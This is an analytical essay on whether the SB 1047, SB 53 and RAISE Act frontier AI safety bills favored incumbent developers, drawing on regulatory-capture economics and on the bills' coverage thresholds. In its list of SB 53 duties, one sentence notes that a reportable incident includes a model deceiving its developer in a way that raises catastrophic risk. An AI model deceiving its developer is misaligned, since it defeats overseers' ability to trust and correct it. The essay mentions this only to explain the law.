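# Did frontier AI safety bills favor incumbent developers?

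## The charge and the three bills

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the most capable AI models: California's Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bills dealt with rare and very large harms, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, and put most of their duties on the companies that train the largest models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are the usual examples of these incumbent developers, the companies already established in building the most capable models. Critics said the duties would favor the incumbents because startups and developers who give their models away would find them harder to meet. They called this regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to serve its own interest rather than the public's.

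### Training runs and open weights

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through a training run, in which computers feed the model text or other data, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over an enormous amount of data. Each arithmetic operation in the run is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of the run.

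Legislators count operations because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, while nobody knows what a model can do until it is trained. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, and it costs more, so a high count indicates both a capable model and a rich developer. The count is still a proxy, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 objected to it for that reason.

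All three bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than that. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) called its models "covered models" and added a condition on cost. It also regulated large computing clusters, and the smallest cluster within its definition could perform 10^20 operations a second. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum and would need longer.

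At the end of the run the developer has a file of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on machines they control, and customers send requests over the internet. These are closed models, whose developers can watch how people use them, change them or withdraw them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which made them open-weight models: anyone could download them and run them on their own hardware. Anyone could also fine-tune them, that is, train them further on extra data, usually at a small part of the original cost. A user who does this can strip out the safeguards too, and the developer cannot call the copies back. (The critics mostly write "open source", a looser term for much the same thing.)

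Open weights matter to the dispute because they let startups that can't afford a frontier training run build products on another developer's model. A law that discouraged developers from publishing weights could therefore hurt startups even if it imposed no duties on them.

### The three bills, by date

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate first passed it on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended text on August 28, and the Senate approved that text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. It would have regulated developers' conduct by requiring them to take precautions before training, keep the ability to shut down their models, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any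 model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom noted in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill also applied to providers of computing power.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final approval on September 13, by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out in writing how they test their models for severe risks and act on the results. The law also creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

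New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators agree to chapter amendments, which in New York are changes to a newly signed law that the governor and legislators negotiate. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed the original act's audit requirement and its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley. The amended act is a disclosure law close to SB 53, but it has a registration duty and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

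The amended act applies from January 1, 2027, and New York has begun to prepare for it. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that a registration portal for large developers opened on November 10, 2026. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### The charge in its makers' words

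The best-known version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar". On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks replied to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

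The charge combines three claims: a large company wanted the state bills, the bills hurt startups, and the safety argument is a pretext. Each can be true without the others. A company can support a law out of real fear and still profit from it, and a law can hurt startups even if every large company opposed it.

The critics disagree about who wanted the bills. Sacks named one company. Sixteen months earlier, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had blamed the industry's leaders as a group. Its *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) attributed many of the more than 400 AI bills then before state legislatures to "the hidden hand of Big Tech", but it identified no company that had asked for SB 1047. A third group, Freedom with AI, blamed the large companies that lead with closed models, calling SB 1047 "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". Its statement appears in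 *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection of objections from the industry association Chamber of Progress. Of the six statements in the association's list of opponents, only this one alleges capture. The other five object to vague enforcement, liability for open-source developers or a general chill on research, and someone could raise any of these objections while believing that the large companies hated the bill.

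Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, shifted the blame again in October 2025, this time to AI safety groups. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused these groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. This complaint about advocacy falls outside the usual meaning of capture, since advocacy groups have no models to sell.

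**Whether the bills burden startups.** The Heritage Foundation wrote that SB 1047 would create "insurmountable barriers to entry", meaning costs or restrictions that burden new competitors more than established companies. It singled out reporting duties on developers with "meager resources". Yet the same article notes that the bill, by then, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it does not explain how a developer with meager resources would have such a model. In objections collected by the Chamber of Progress, its lawyer Jess Miers made a better argument, that developers of new models would have to invest heavily in compliance before they knew whether they had a viable product. That would be a handicap for a well-funded newcomer that could cross the $100 million threshold but lacked an incumbent's income.

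Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, another critic on the same list, argued that developers who publish their weights would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". Developers of closed models face much less of this risk because outsiders cannot download the weights and retrain them. Whether the final text of SB 1047 imposed such liability depends on its definitions, especially how it treated models that someone else had altered.

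A rule can burden small companies more than large ones without keeping the small ones out of the market. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, a column in *Fortune*, grants that large restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is loose, since opening a restaurant does not take $100 million of computing, but it illustrates the distinction. The critics tend to argue that the burden is unequal, but only assert that it shuts competitors out.

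**Whether safety is a pretext.** On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but he complained that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for" and said somebody should ask why. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him, quotes his remarks at length. So he accuses people of exaggerating the dangers for gain, not of inventing them, and exaggeration is harder to disprove.

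The text of a bill such as SB 53 can't show whether its supporters were frightened or calculating. Sacks offered a test of his own in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had called for the industry to pace its development. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he told them to slow down without waiting for a regulatory framework; if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The test is weaker than it sounds, because a company that sincerely feared the technology might also refuse to slow down alone, reasoning that less careful rivals would pass it.

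Financial ties are also ambiguous evidence. Another Townhall column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), points out that investors in Anthropic also fund groups that campaign for AI safety. They might fund those groups to protect their investment from competitors, or they might believe the risk is serious and put money wherever it seems likely to help.

Amodei answered the charge in August 2026. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favored exempt companies below some level of revenue or training cost. Readers can check the exemptions but can't learn from them what Anthropic wanted, though exempting smaller rivals would be an unlikely way to try to shut them out.

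These attacks also target different laws and proposals. The Heritage Foundation and the Chamber of Progress criticized drafts of SB 1047 that set up a regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The Chamber also attacked a certification under penalty of perjury. The legislature dropped both provisions before it passed the bill. Sacks's post of October 2025 names no bill, but its phrase about state regulation clearly covers SB 53 and presumably RAISE, which was then waiting for Hochul's signature. In August 2026 he warned of "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. He meant a proposed national body that would test and approve models before release, and Freedom Bunker reports his prediction that it would "become pure regulatory capture". None of the three bills requires a government test before a model is released, so those remarks carry little weight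 against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whether or not they are right about a federal agency.

### What would count as evidence

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a safety rule costs a newcomer more than an incumbent, but whether a particular bill met them is a question of fact. Part of the answer is in the bills' texts, which specify who has to comply and with what. The texts also rule out some complaints, because a company whose training runs stay below the thresholds has no duties as a developer, even if it depends on a larger company that does. If a law mostly requires documents that incumbents were already publishing voluntarily, it adds little to their costs, while a newcomer may have to start from nothing. Cost estimates could quantify that difference, but estimates made before a law takes effect are forecasts, often by people with a stake in the answer.

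The best evidence on whether large companies wanted the bills is their letters to legislators, lobbying, and public support or opposition at the time. These show what a company asked for, but not why, or what it may have said in private. Successive drafts show what changed after the companies objected, though the changes may have had other causes. The bills that large developers backed later are also useful evidence, because a company reveals more of its preferences when it helps write a law than when it reacts to someone else's.

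The drafting record also bears on a different accusation, often confused with the first, that large companies got the laws weakened. This would also be capture on the usual definition, but it weakens the argument that the laws were meant to burden startups. A company that wants a law to burden its rivals has reason to keep the requirements it can meet more easily than they can. Removing an audit or a ban on deployment spares every developer who would have faced it, including newcomers. Proof that OpenAI or Google softened a bill therefore doesn't show that the bill kept anyone out.

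There is very little evidence about outcomes. SB 1047 never took effect, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the amended RAISE Act does not yet apply to anyone. Even a longer record would be hard to interpret. According to Kahn, Amodei expects AI to concentrate economic power because of the computing needed to train and run the strongest models, so one would expect few new frontier developers in 2026 with or without these laws.

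## How a safety law could favor established companies

Long before anyone proposed regulating AI, economists had worked out most of the ways a regulation can help the companies it regulates. Their theories explain why a company might want a costly law. They also imply what else should be true if a law works that way, which makes it possible to test the claim that the three bills favored established companies.

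### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. The United States limited oil imports, at a cost to the country of $5 billion or more a year. Stigler argued that refiners had not asked for cash instead because they would have had to share it with every new company that entered the business. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

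None of the three AI bills created a license of that kind. If they favored incumbents, they did so by raising costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), explains how a dominant company can profit when its rivals' costs rise. It compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A rival whose costs rise cuts its output, so the dominant company can immediately raise its price or take more of the market without first taking a loss, even if the rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

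Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that accept the market price. Suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by ΔMC, and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The fringe produces less and the price rises. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

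ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, εₛ measures how strongly the fringe's output responds to price, and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. With ε at 1, εₛ at 2 and σ at one half, the right-hand side is 2, so the rule would have to raise the fringe's marginal cost by more than twice the rise in the dominant firm's average cost. A company may therefore lose from a rule that raises its rivals' costs somewhat more than its own.

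The theory of raising rivals' costs fits AI safety laws less closely than people who cite it tend to assume. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that traditional work on the strategy dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. A written safety framework costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. It does not raise marginal cost, so a rival that stays in the market has no reason to produce less. Such a fixed cost helps the incumbent mainly when it drives a rival out or deters new entrants.

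Companies that want a law for these reasons rarely have to argue for it alone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations and being surprised that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared such companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and gain when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists want the same law for moral reasons and lobby hard for it. In the version that critics apply to AI, safety groups are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. The theory assumes that the Baptists are sincere, so showing that safety advocates are sincere doesn't refute it. But it does require that some company gains from the law and at least doesn't oppose it.

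### A fixed cost on a small firm

Suppose that complying with a law costs every covered developer the same amount, F. For a developer with revenue R, the burden is F/R. If F is $1 million, a developer with revenue of $10 million pays a tenth of it, while one with $10 billion pays a hundredth of one percent. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

A newcomer will enter if its expected profit, before entry and compliance costs, exceeds the cost of entry, E, plus F. Even if F/R is high, the law therefore deters only newcomers whose expected profit lies between E and E + F. If a training run costs $100 million and compliance costs $1 million, the law deters only newcomers that expected a profit of less than $1 million after paying for the training run. The range widens if the law's requirements are unclear, because F then includes the risk of penalties and lawsuits.

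Revenue is also a poor measure of a new AI company's ability to pay, because the company may have raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing. Its F/R would be very high even if F were small relative to its cash.

Legislators can exempt small companies, which sets F at zero for them. F/R is then highest for companies that have just outgrown the exemption. An exemption is some evidence against capture, but less than it seems, because Stigler expected small firms to benefit from regulation. Under the oil import program, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 percent. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. But he was describing industries with many firms, and very few companies train frontier models, so his explanation fits the AI bills less well.

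A threshold based on training computation also tends to exempt developers who could not afford to comply, as Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But Dean Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Anderljung and colleagues worry instead that better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, and they suggest lowering it over time. That might be right for safety, but it would bring smaller developers under the law even sooner.

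### Duties modeled on the incumbents' own methods

A law can also burden newcomers more than incumbents by requiring what the incumbents already do. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues against most technology-specific legislation, Gregory Dickinson says that dominant technology companies promote their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to follow them. Legislators are inclined to listen because the companies know more than they do. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which argues that AI is especially exposed to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, the industry knows more about it than its regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

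A safety law may resemble incumbents' practices for an innocent reason. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers try out safety practices, that these practices then develop into standards, and that the standards eventually become the basis of legal requirements. A legislature that followed this advice would end up with a law similar to what incumbents already do, and it would know that at least one company had managed to comply. Newcomers might save money by copying published frameworks that incumbents had paid to develop. The resemblance puts newcomers at a disadvantage when the law requires a method that suits a large organization, such as a dedicated testing department, and accepts no substitute.

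Setting the standard is also not always in a company's interest. Puller (2006), writing about environmental and safety regulation, weighs the gain from raising rivals' costs against a "ratchet" effect, in which a firm that shows it can meet a stricter standard then has to meet it. An AI company that publishes an ambitious safety framework runs this risk because, if legislators copy the framework into law, the company can no longer quietly drop the parts that turn out to be expensive.

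### Costs that fall on one large rival

A rule that applies equally to every company can still put some at a disadvantage because of how they produce their goods, even if they are not small. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of the *Pennington* antitrust case in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs most for companies that relied heavily on labor. The dominant firms relied more on machinery, so their costs rose less.

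AI developers differ in similar ways. One may publish its model weights while another sells access to a closed model, and two equally rich developers may already have safety staffs of very different sizes. A legal requirement that burdened one kind of developer more than another could help one large company against another without affecting startups. It would meet the definition of raising rivals' costs but would not protect incumbents as a group.

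If this is what happened, the large companies should have split over the bill according to how much it would burden each of them. If they all opposed it, that would suggest that none expected to gain enough from a rival's difficulties to cover its own costs. Support from one company would be only weak evidence that it expected a competitive advantage, because a developer with a large safety staff might support a safety law for the same reason it hired the staff.

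### Limits on open-weight release

Stigler observed that industries also use the state against substitutes, as when butter producers seek to suppress margarine. His main example was the contest between railroads and trucks in the early 1930s, when every state limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one, even though the number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how its load wears the road.

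He then compared limits across the states. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed mainly on short hauls), and where more of the highways had good surfaces. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation. So the limits reflected both the railroads' interest and the condition of the roads, as one would expect if legislators listened to the railroads and also wanted to protect the roads.

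People can use an open-weight model instead of a closed one. A closed developer would therefore gain from a rule that only someone in control of every copy could obey, such as a duty to monitor use or to shut a model down after release. But the same rule also has a safety rationale, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Ball accepts that they can, though when he wrote he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks. The wording of such a duty doesn't show whether legislators supported it for safety or to protect closed developers. A distinction like the one in Texas, which corresponded to differences in competition rather than danger, would be much stronger evidence of protectionism.

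### Weak rules in place of stronger ones

Sometimes a company wants a law because it fears a worse one. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it shielded the companies from hasty and hostile legislation. The letter is evidence only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the railroads to capture the commission. Scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that they had, as Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*.

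Dickinson gives a more recent example, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators rushed the act through to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by a real-estate developer. According to Dickinson, they relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements, and the industry worked to shape the bill rather than defeat it. He adds that the act did expand users' rights and that the industry's influence did not require anyone to act in bad faith.

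A weak AI law could benefit large developers in the same way, especially if it also overrode state or local laws, which is known as preemption.

### What each route predicts

| Route | Bill text | Company positions | Market outcome | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Same duties at every size, or a low threshold | Large companies accept it; small covered ones object | Small developers leave, sell out or stay below the threshold | Small developers are exempt; covered newcomers keep entering |
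| Incumbents' methods | Prescribes particular tests or procedures | Companies that already use them give support | Newcomers delay releases to adopt the same methods | Developers may choose their methods; incumbents have to change theirs |
| One large rival | Duty depends on business model or technique | Large companies split by exposure | The exposed rival loses customers or changes its product | Large companies all take the same side |
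| Open weights | Duties that require control of every copy; liability for other people's changes | Closed developers support; open-weight developers object | Covered developers publish fewer weights, or publish later | Duties end at release; closed developers object too |
| Weak rules | Duties match current practice; preemption | Companies fight strong drafts, then back a weaker one | Entry stays the same; stronger proposals stall | Companies fight the weak version too; stronger laws follow |

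If closed developers opposed a strict bill, that would be evidence against a plan to suppress open weights, but it would be expected if they wanted a weaker bill. Opposition is also better evidence about a company's motives than about a law's effects, because a company will oppose a law that costs it money even if the law costs a startup proportionally more.

Evidence of a safety law's effect on the market is the hardest to find. Companies that never started leave no record, and a fall in open-weight releases could result from a change in business strategy rather than the law.

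### Legislatures and agencies

*Capturing Regulatory Reality*, a reassessment of Stigler more than forty years later, faults him for exaggerating the power of business and for treating elected legislators and agency officials as the same. The difference matters for AI because a legislature passes a bill once, mostly in public, while an agency deals with the same few companies year after year and often depends on them for expertise. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues list both capture and the concentration of power in licensed companies among the dangers of their own proposal, though they favor government oversight and consider licensing an option. They suggest subsidies to limit compliance costs for smaller organizations.

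Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but he worries less about AI companies capturing it than about other industries and professions doing so. He writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though he offers little evidence for this. In his view, doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies stand to lose if AI can do their work, and a central regulator would give them a single "legal chokepoint" at which to press for restrictions. They might, for instance, ask it to require that a licensed professional review AI output in their field. Such rules would hurt OpenAI as well as startups. Ball's argument therefore gives little support to the claim that safety regulation protects incumbents, even though both lead to the conclusion that a central regulator is a bad idea.

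### A law's origin and its effect

Stigler thought one could infer why a regulation exists from what it does. Carpenter and Moss object to this inference and give examples of economists who made it. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that federal workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more than large ones, and concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device". W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the federal standard on cotton dust once they complied with it, and presumed they liked the barrier it created for new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public supports it, because of inertia, or because American political institutions make any change difficult.

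Viscusi's case also shows that a company's support for a law after it passes can be misleading evidence of where the law came from. A company may fight a law, lose, spend the money to comply, and then defend the law because the next entrant will have to spend the same.

A law can favor incumbents without regulatory capture. Almost any safety rule with a fixed cost slightly favors them, even one that legislators pass over the industry's objections. Capture can also produce a law that doesn't affect how easily new companies can enter the market, as when large developers get a duty removed for everyone.

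Proving capture is harder than proving either kind of effect. The Regulatory Review quotes Carpenter and Moss's definition, under which regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Proving that SB 53 fits this definition would require showing what the public interest required, how far the law departed from it, and what the companies did to bring that about. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about what the public interest required. Those who think the danger is imaginary will see every duty in the law as a departure from it, while others who consider the danger grave will object to the removal of duties during the legislative process.

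*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a New Rambler review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition of capture exceptionally demanding and notes that they admit in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the airline board of the early 1970s comes closest, but even there they find the evidence weaker than most people suppose. The claim that a law keeps competitors out is easier to test, because it doesn't require establishing anyone's motives or agreeing on how dangerous the models are.

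## Who each bill covered

A law can keep a competitor out only if it applies to that competitor or to a company the competitor depends on. All three bills combine the threshold of 10^26 operations with a financial test. The financial tests differ, and they determine how each bill would treat a new laboratory that has raised a lot of money but has very little revenue.

### The definitions

California's SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing used to train it also cost more than $100 million. Developers had to value that computing at the average market price of cloud services when training began. A company that paid less than the rental price because it owned its chips therefore could not use its lower costs to stay under the threshold.

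The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 borrowed this pair of conditions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted only the final training run toward the cost, which left out failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Its duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million "in compute costs in aggregate" on training such models. Training one ordinary frontier model was enough to meet the aggregate test, so the test made a difference only to developers of distilled models, for which the act set a lower cost threshold. A company that spent $100 million on twenty smaller models would have had no duties.

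SB 53 replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in gross revenue during the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, repeats both definitions almost word for word.

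| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Same as SB 53 |
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Any AI model | General-purpose models only | General-purpose models only |
| Money | Training cost over $100 million | Training cost over $100 million, and over $100 million spent on frontier models in total | None for the lower tier; revenue over $500 million for the upper | Same as SB 53 |
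| Tiers of developer | One | One | Two | Two |
| Universities | No exemption in the definitions | Exempt for academic research | No exemption | New York institutions exempt for academic research |
| Link to the state | None in the definitions | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, later amendments raised the threshold to $500 million and gave developers below it a simpler report to publish.

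In both laws, "affiliate" covers only a person who controls the developer, whom the developer controls, or who shares a controlling owner with it. A technology group therefore can't avoid the upper tier by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing. But an investor's revenue doesn't count toward the laboratory's if the investor doesn't control it, even if it has invested billions of dollars. Neither law defines control, which could matter for a startup whose largest investor also supplies its computing and sits on its board.

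### What the lower tier must still do

Short accounts of these laws often leave out the lower tier. A National Law Review article on SB 53 treats most small businesses and startups as exempt, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes New York's law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Both descriptions are right about nearly every startup, because almost none have trained a model on this scale, but they are wrong about any startup that has.

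A startup that has not trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53. One that has is a frontier developer even if its revenue is zero, and it must do the following:

- Publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
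- Report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.
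- Let employees who work on the risk of such incidents report serious dangers or violations of the law, refrain from retaliating against them, and notify them of these rights.
- Explain any redactions in the documents it publishes and keep the full versions for five years.

The required transparency report contains about as much information as an ordinary product page, and a developer can include it in a system card, a document that many developers already publish with a model. Critical safety incidents are also rare by definition, because three of the four kinds require actual harm and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

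Small frontier developers don't have to publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, send the state regular summaries about models they use internally, or set up an anonymous reporting channel. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large frontier developers. A small developer that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law but not face this penalty. The employee protections are easier to enforce because employees can sue under them and courts can award attorney's fees. The act also leaves remedies under other laws in place, so a small developer might still face consequences for ignoring its other duties.

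New York's lower tier has the same transparency report and ban on misleading statements as California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the act has no employee protections. Its civil penalties for these duties again name only large frontier developers. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, notes that smaller firms must still comply with the transparency requirement if they meet the definition of a frontier developer.

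Startups below 10^26 operations are exempt, while those above that threshold have light duties and little exposure to fines until their revenue passes $500 million.

### What a 10^26 run costs

How many startups could ever reach the threshold depends on the price of computing. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours

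69.4 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million

A cluster of 20,000 such chips would need almost five months.

The assumed speed is reasonable for the hardware developers used when California debated SB 1047. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for large training runs, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data from one another, so 40 percent of the peak is a plausible average. Newer chips are faster but may also rent for more, and only the ratio of price to speed affects the result.

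The $2 price is less certain because rental prices vary by provider and contract length and have changed considerably since 2024. The same run would cost $278 million at $4 an hour and $100 million at $1.44. Under these assumptions, a developer that met SB 1047's first condition would therefore usually have met the second.

The estimate leaves out salaries, data, experiments and failed runs, which a new laboratory also has to pay for, so it understates the cost of becoming a frontier developer.

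If computing becomes cheaper, the two kinds of threshold move apart:

| Price of computing | Cost of a 10^26 run | Smallest run covered by SB 1047 | Smallest run covered by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | $139 million | Just over 10^26 | Just over 10^26 |
| Half as much | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Just over 10^26 |
| A tenth as much | $14 million | 7.2 × 10^26 | Just over 10^26 |

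(The SB 1047 column assumes that California would have kept the computing threshold at 10^26. From 2027 a state agency could have changed it.)

Under a cost condition, a developer that spends less than $100 million on a training run stays outside the law however powerful its model becomes. SB 1047 would have raised that figure each year with inflation, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) stressed that only the legislature could otherwise change it. The committee also wrote that the bill did "not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". The threshold supports that claim only for startups that couldn't spend $100 million on one run, because any startup that did would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements.

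Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so falling computing prices could bring more companies under it. If computing cost a tenth as much, a company with $14 million to spend on a run could become a frontier developer, though it would have only the lower tier's duties until its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. At 2024 prices, SB 53's design was clearly better for a new frontier laboratory. It might be slightly worse if 10^26 operations became very cheap, because SB 1047 would have exempted such a laboratory entirely.

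### Four developers

| Developer | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup using another company's model through an API | No duties as a developer | None | None |
| New laboratory with a 10^26 run and little revenue | All duties, if the run cost over $100 million | All duties, on the same condition | Lower tier |
| Foreign open-weight developer with a 10^26 run | All duties, if the run cost over $100 million | The same, if the model reaches New York | Lower or upper tier, depending on revenue; New York's law only if the model reaches the state |
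| Large technology company with a frontier model | All duties | All duties | Upper tier |

A startup can build a legal or medical product by using an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model that runs on another company's computers. Such a startup trains no model, so it isn't a developer under any of the bills. The National Law Review guide to the RAISE Act notes that buying an ordinary AI application also does not automatically bring a business under the developer requirements. One loosely written penalty clause in the amended act refers to "any person" who operates "a large frontier model", a phrase the act never defines, in New York without a current filing. But the clause concerns filings that its section requires only from large frontier developers.

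The law could still affect such a startup through its supplier. A developer might pass on its compliance costs, delay a model or withhold it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so a startup might have lost access to a model altogether. That would harm the startup, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that the laws protect incumbents from startups, since the supplier would lose the sale.

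The critics' case is strongest for a new laboratory. Suppose one has raised $1 billion, spent $139 million on one training run and earned $5 million. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have treated it the same as Google. SB 1047 also imposed many of its duties before training began, which supports the complaint by the Chamber of Progress's lawyer about the timing of compliance costs. SB 53 requires the same laboratory to publish a short report only when it releases the model, though the law's rules on incidents and employees apply even if it never does.

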